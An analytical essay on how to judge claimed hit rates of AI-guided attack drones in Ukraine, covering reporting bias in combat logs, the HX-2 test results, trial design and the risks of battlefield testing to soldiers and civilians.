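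A developer may know about a secret test, but also has a commercial reason to make the technology sound advanced. Drones without a data link may leave no video or operator's log, so the lack of a public record doesn't show that the claim is false. But without a record, outsiders can't check how many of the ten drones found a target, or whether everyone they killed was a soldier. Even if the account is accurate, it describes only one test, which isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

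Similar claims have often turned out to describe less autonomy than they implied. Russian experts have said that drones that determine their own targets already kill people, but the Modern War Institute thinks the experts probably mean drones that guide themselves in the final approach after an operator has approved the strike. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely.

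### The claimed rise from 10 to 70–80 per cent

The best-known figures for AI guidance, from CSIS's interviews, are success rates of about 10 to 20 per cent for ordinary drones and about 70 to 80 per cent for drones with autonomous navigation. CSIS does not say how many launches these figures cover. It also notes that Ukrainian forces expect drones with autonomous navigation to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than an exact point on it, so some successes might not count as hits elsewhere.

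CSIS describes the improvement as three to four times, which fits a rise from 20 per cent. A rise from 10 per cent would be at least seven times. The interviews also suggest that AI guidance cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. That agrees with the success rates, but may be the same estimate expressed differently.

Oleksiy Babenko, who founded the manufacturer Vyriy Drone, gives nearly the same figures but credits a different cause. In CSIS's *Closing the Loop*, he says that accuracy can rise from 10 per cent to 70–80 per cent "within a single upgrade cycle" through close contact between soldiers and engineers, continued training and feedback. AI guidance may have been one of the upgrades, but his statement doesn't separate its effect from that of better crews or a better radio. Both sets of figures come from CSIS's conversations with people in the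 same industry, so his don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

The comparison also depends on which ordinary drone is the baseline. Some drones trail an optical fibre instead of using a radio link, which makes them immune to jamming. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, Molloy describes fibre and automatic final guidance as two responses to the same problem. If jamming causes most of the misses by radio-controlled drones, AI guidance will show a much larger advantage over them than over fibre-controlled drones.

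AI guidance could plausibly raise hit rates a lot under jamming, because a drone that no longer needs its radio link avoids a common cause of failure. The size of the gain is unknown, but a small trial could detect one as large as claimed. A unit could toss a coin before each of 40 launches to decide whether the crew switches the guidance on. If the true hit rates were 20 per cent without guidance and 70 per cent with it, the unit would expect about 4 hits in 20 launches without guidance and 14 in 20 with it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The crew would have to pick the target before the toss, because otherwise it might choose easier targets when the guidance was on.

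### Western drones at home and at the front

Ukrainian soldiers told CSIS that their forces quickly lost American drones with autonomous features over the forests around Kharkiv. The drones had recently undergone testing in the United States. Their vision software had trouble picking out objects and navigating above unbroken green trees, and GPS jamming made navigation harder still. CSIS doesn't name the drones or say how many there were, so the account doesn't give a loss rate. It does illustrate how forest cover and GPS jamming can be much worse together than separately, because a drone may get by over a forest if GPS works, and may not need GPS over a desert where its software can navigate by sight.

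The German HX-2, made by Helsing, has the fullest public record of any Western AI-equipped strike drone. In December 2025, Germany's military chief, Carsten Breuer, put the probability of destroying a target in recent German tests at more than 90 per cent. *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* (Kohanets and Frolova) also reports a leaked October result in which the HX-2 hit in all 17 attempts, and two misses by the Virtus, made by Helsing's rival Stark. Seventeen hits in 17 attempts show with 95 per cent confidence only that the HX-2's hit rate in those conditions was above 84 per cent.

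In Ukraine, the HX-2 hit its target in only 5 of 14 cases, according to a Ukrainian document that the German newspaper Welt obtained and Militarnyi's *WELT* summarises. The 95 per cent interval for the true hit rate is wide, from 13 to 65 per cent, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the results in Germany. If the drone were equally likely to hit in both countries, the probability that all nine misses would fall among the Ukrainian cases would be about 1 in 10,000. Something else must have differed, such as the conditions, drones, crews or scoring.

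The reports give different causes. Welt mostly blamed faults unrelated to Russian air defences, including unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets, and touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* blamed Russian jamming. Both could be partly right, because jamming can make video unstable even when no air-defence unit fires.

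Bloomberg reported a worse problem in one Ukrainian unit's front-line tests, where only 25 per cent of HX-2s launched. The 14 cases can't include those failed launches, since 36 per cent of the cases ended in a hit, more than the share that launched. If the two figures described the same batch of drones, only about 9 per cent of attempted launches would have led to a hit, and a buyer who saw only the 36 per cent figure would miss most of the failures.

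These results are also weak evidence about the AI. According to RBC-Ukraine, the drones lacked some of their planned AI functions, and jamming repeatedly cut them off from their operators. Automatic guidance is meant to handle such loss of contact, so the tests may partly reflect how the HX-2 performs without it.

Helsing disputes much of this. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the officially documented hit rate of the first flights was "encouraging" and that it was too early to judge front-line performance. Helsing denied a high failure rate at take-off and said it didn't know of the presentation Bloomberg relied on. According to Kyiv Post, Germany's defence ministry told reporters that its management had not reviewed or approved that presentation.

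Later reports describe better results. Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade say that about 80 per cent of the HX-2s they launch hit their targets, according to DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, which retells a video by a Ukrainian state outlet. Helsing may have fixed the early faults, and the brigade may have become skilled with the drone. Without a count of launches, the figure may also be too high because the soldiers remember the successful ones best.

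| Drone and conditions | Source of the figure | Launches | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small drones, combat | Interviews by CSIS | not given | 10–20% |
| Small drones with autonomous navigation, combat | Interviews by CSIS | not given | 70–80% |
| HX-2, German trial | Leaked result, via Kohanets and Frolova | 17 | 100% |
| HX-2, Ukraine, possibly without some AI functions | Ukrainian document, via Militarnyi | 14 | 36% |
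| HX-2, strikes behind Russian lines | Soldiers, via DraftIDF | not given | about 80% |

### How armies count hits

Ukraine recorded 819,737 drone strikes on video in 2025, according to DroneXL (2026). Molloy reports that Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 small attack drones a month that year, or at least 2.4 million in all. The share of drones that hit can't be calculated from these two figures, because some drones drop bombs and return, so one drone can account for many strikes, and other strikes go unfilmed. The strike total also combines strikes by AI-guided drones with those by a much larger number of ordinary ones.

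Units send video and reports to shared systems such as Delta, the defence ministry's battlefield map. The ministry can select useful footage from its wider collection and let companies train models on it inside a protected military network. Kasapoğlu's *Ukraine's Drone War* calls this collection an unparalleled dataset for training Western military AI. It may well be, but a failure rate can't be calculated from film of successful attacks alone, even though a model can learn to recognise a tank from it.

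Video can also fail to show what the software did. From late 2023, recordings from the Russian Lancet drone showed a box around the target and the words "target locked". In February 2024, the journalist David Hambling noticed that both had disappeared from new videos and concluded that Russia had withdrawn the feature. Several experts found this plausible. But as Breaking Defense points out, the earlier videos couldn't show whether the software was steering the drone or just highlighting the target for the pilot.

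People sometimes count hits that no camera recorded. After Ukrainian FP-1 long-range drones attacked a port in June, the chief designer at Fire Point, which makes them, told Janes that video had confirmed hits on four warships and telemetry had confirmed nine more on other targets. The drones sent their last telemetry about 100 metres from their targets, when they could still miss or crash. Janes had seen evidence of a hit on only one of the warships.

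Companies also want to advertise their products as "battle-tested in Ukraine", so a firm has little reason to publish its misses.

### The effect of missing misses

Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and 30 hit. It logs all 30 hits, because the pilots have good video and want credit. It logs only a fifth of the 70 misses, or 14, because many drones vanish from the screen and the crew moves on to the next one. The log then contains 30 hits in 44 launches, an apparent hit rate of 68 per cent.

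The distortion is easiest to calculate in odds:

apparent odds = true odds × (share of hits logged / share of misses logged).

Here the true odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1/0.2 gives odds of 2.14, or a rate of 68 per cent. A second unit that flies equally good drones but logs every launch will report 30 per cent. Anyone comparing the two logs might attribute the difference to the first unit's software.

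The same formula gives a rough check on the claims made to CSIS. If the guidance had no effect and the baseline was accurate, a true hit rate of 20 per cent would appear as 70 per cent only if crews logged about 11 per cent of AI-guided misses. If the true rate were 10 per cent, they could log no more than about 5 per cent. That much omission is possible in a firm's sales material but less likely in a unit's own records, so unlogged misses could more easily explain part of the claimed gain than all of it.

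Crews may also record some hits as lost drones, because a drone that loses its link and then finds the target by itself sends back no video of the impact. This error makes AI guidance look less effective than it is, and it is largest in heavy jamming, where the guidance should help most.

A count of launches limits both errors. If the unit knows that it launched 100 drones but has results for only 44, of which 30 were hits, the true hit rate must lie between 30 per cent, if all the others missed, and 86 per cent, if they all hit. That range accounts for the missing results, but it is too wide to be much use for buying drones. The unit can narrow it by picking one launch in ten at random before take-off and sending an observer drone to film it. The results of those launches are a fair sample of the rest, provided the observer usually survives to see the impact.

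### How quickly each side adapts

Ukrainian drone operators told CSIS that either side often needs less than a week to find a way to trick the other's AI models. One method is to put tyres on top of a tank, which changes its outline from above. In CSIS's other study, manufacturers say their software can identify decoys and camouflage that deceive people. Both claims can be true, since a model may recognise an old disguise but not a new one.

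The radio frequencies drones use also change quickly. In 2023, small attack drones mostly used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025, Molloy found, they were operating anywhere from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and jammers along the front could not cover the whole range. A hit rate from 2023 therefore reflects different jamming conditions from one recorded in 2025, even for the same airframe.

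The FP-1 had the sharpest reported decline in success rate. Its manufacturer's chief executive said the rate fell from about 70 per cent to 10 per cent as Russian air defences adapted, though it may now be recovering, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*. The FP-1 isn't described as AI-guided, so the decline is evidence about how fast an enemy adapts, not about learned software. The figure is more believable than most because a manufacturer gains little by reporting that its weapon has become less effective.

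When countermeasures arrive this often, the speed of retraining can matter as much as the best hit rate. Suppose a new model hits 70 per cent of the time for a week, then 20 per cent once the enemy learns to fool it. If the developer takes two weeks to retrain it, the hit rate averages 37 per cent over the whole cycle. If retraining takes only two days, the average is 59 per cent. A buyer should therefore ask for the dates of a company's past updates as well as its best results.

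### Using combat data properly

The most useful change is to create the record before anyone knows the result. The control station can open an entry when the crew arms the drone, and an entry without a confirmed result stays marked "unknown". Crews under fire won't fill in long forms, so the equipment should record most of the following automatically:

- the time, place, drone type and software version;
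- the weather, terrain, jamming and type of target;
- who or what was steering at each stage, and when the link failed;
- the result, and whether the evidence for it is video, the last telemetry or a later inspection;
- any sign that the drone attacked the wrong thing;
- how often the operator rejected the software's suggestion.

An operator who never rejects suggestions may have stopped checking them, so The Cipher Brief recommends treating it as a warning when operators under heavy load approve nearly every one.

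Analysts can then give older launches less weight, for example by choosing a half-life, the time after which a result counts half as much. This invented log covers one drone over 12 weeks, with a half-life of four weeks.

| Age of the results | Launches | Hits | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 200 | 140 | 1/8 |
| 8 weeks | 100 | 50 | 1/4 |
| 4 weeks | 60 | 24 | 1/2 |
| this week | 40 | 10 | 1 |

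The drone has 224 hits in 400 launches, or 56 per cent, and weighting reduces this to the equivalent of 52 hits in 120, or 43 per cent. Both figures are well above this week's 25 per cent. A half-life of one week gives 27 per cent, but that estimate relies almost entirely on the latest 40 launches, whose 95 per cent interval runs from 13 to 41 per cent. The analyst can choose between half-lives by checking which would have best predicted the following week's hit rate in past data.

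Discounting suits gradual change. If the enemy suddenly starts covering all its tanks with tyres, even the previous day's launches are out of date. The analyst should then treat the new disguise as a separate condition, as with jamming in the guided-shell example, and test it on a range. Thirty flights at a bare vehicle and thirty at one covered in tyres, in random order, might produce 24 hits on the bare vehicle and 9 on the covered one. After retraining the model, the team repeats both sets, because learning to recognise tyres may have made it worse at recognising bare tanks.

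Ukraine already tests drones on ranges between rounds of combat. In the September 2026 test, seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. Their drones had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres and finish the attack with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies passed, which required two hits.

That is a sensible filter for a country that needs drones immediately, but it measures reliability poorly. A drone that hits half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing, and a pass shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the hit rate is above 14 per cent. Six passes out of seven are better evidence about the group than about any one company. The ministry would learn more by logging every launch of the first few hundred drones it buys from each company. In a separate range trial, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine flew drones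 from eight manufacturers at distances of up to 25 kilometres under several kinds of jamming. Those conditions were closer to the ones that defeated the American drones.

### Whether to test in a war

In July 2025, Ukraine's defence innovation agency, Brave1, opened a scheme called Test in Ukraine, which lets foreign companies send AI-enabled drones and other new weapons for battlefield trials. CSIS supports this kind of testing, arguing that no range in Arizona can reproduce the front and that the main thing to learn is how a creative enemy responds. The forest problem showed up quickly in combat, and in a long war a delay also leads to more deaths. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense that a 20 per cent success rate is often good enough for a country fighting for its existence.

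Some of Ukrainian drone makers' advantage comes from easy access to test ranges and to the soldiers who use their products, which has little to do with war. Chris Bonzagni, a former programme manager at the Pentagon's innovation unit, told CSIS that American drone makers struggle to get access to domestic test ranges, especially for electronic warfare. CSIS adds that they often face months of delay and prohibitive costs. The United States could give its companies similar access to ranges and soldiers without sending anything to the front. In the Army's desert experiment in July 2026, for example, overheating and broken links appeared within days.

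Results from Ukraine may not apply elsewhere either. A network trained to find Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields has the same weakness over a Pacific island as the American drones had over Kharkiv. CSIS argues that the enemy's methods are worth learning in any theatre, which is fair for tactics and rapid updating but much less convincing for hit rates. Molloy cautions that the lessons are not universal and that each country has to adapt them to its own circumstances.

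People near the front bear the risk of a battlefield trial. Soldiers who depend on a drone that won't take off may be exposed while they try the next one, and civilians have even less say in the trial than soldiers do. OECD's *Ukraine Launches Platform for Foreign AI-Enabled Weapons Testing in Active War Zone* (2025) lists the testing platform as a hazard, with no harm reported at that time. Kasapoğlu relays an account from Ukrainian contacts that Russian drone crews train by hunting civilians in Kherson.

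Hit rates don't count attacks on the wrong people, and the other published figures for AI-guided drones don't either. Even if only one in 1,000 of the strikes that Ukraine filmed in 2025 had hit a civilian, there would have been about 820 such strikes that year. To show that its drone has a lower rate than that, a company would need about 3,000 well-observed attacks with no civilians hit, and an observer may not be able to tell from the air who was inside a vehicle. A foreign developer should therefore have to show on a range that its drone rejects civilian vehicles and dummies placed among the targets before any unit flies it near a village. The company and the unit also need to agree in advance on who can stop the trial and for what reasons.
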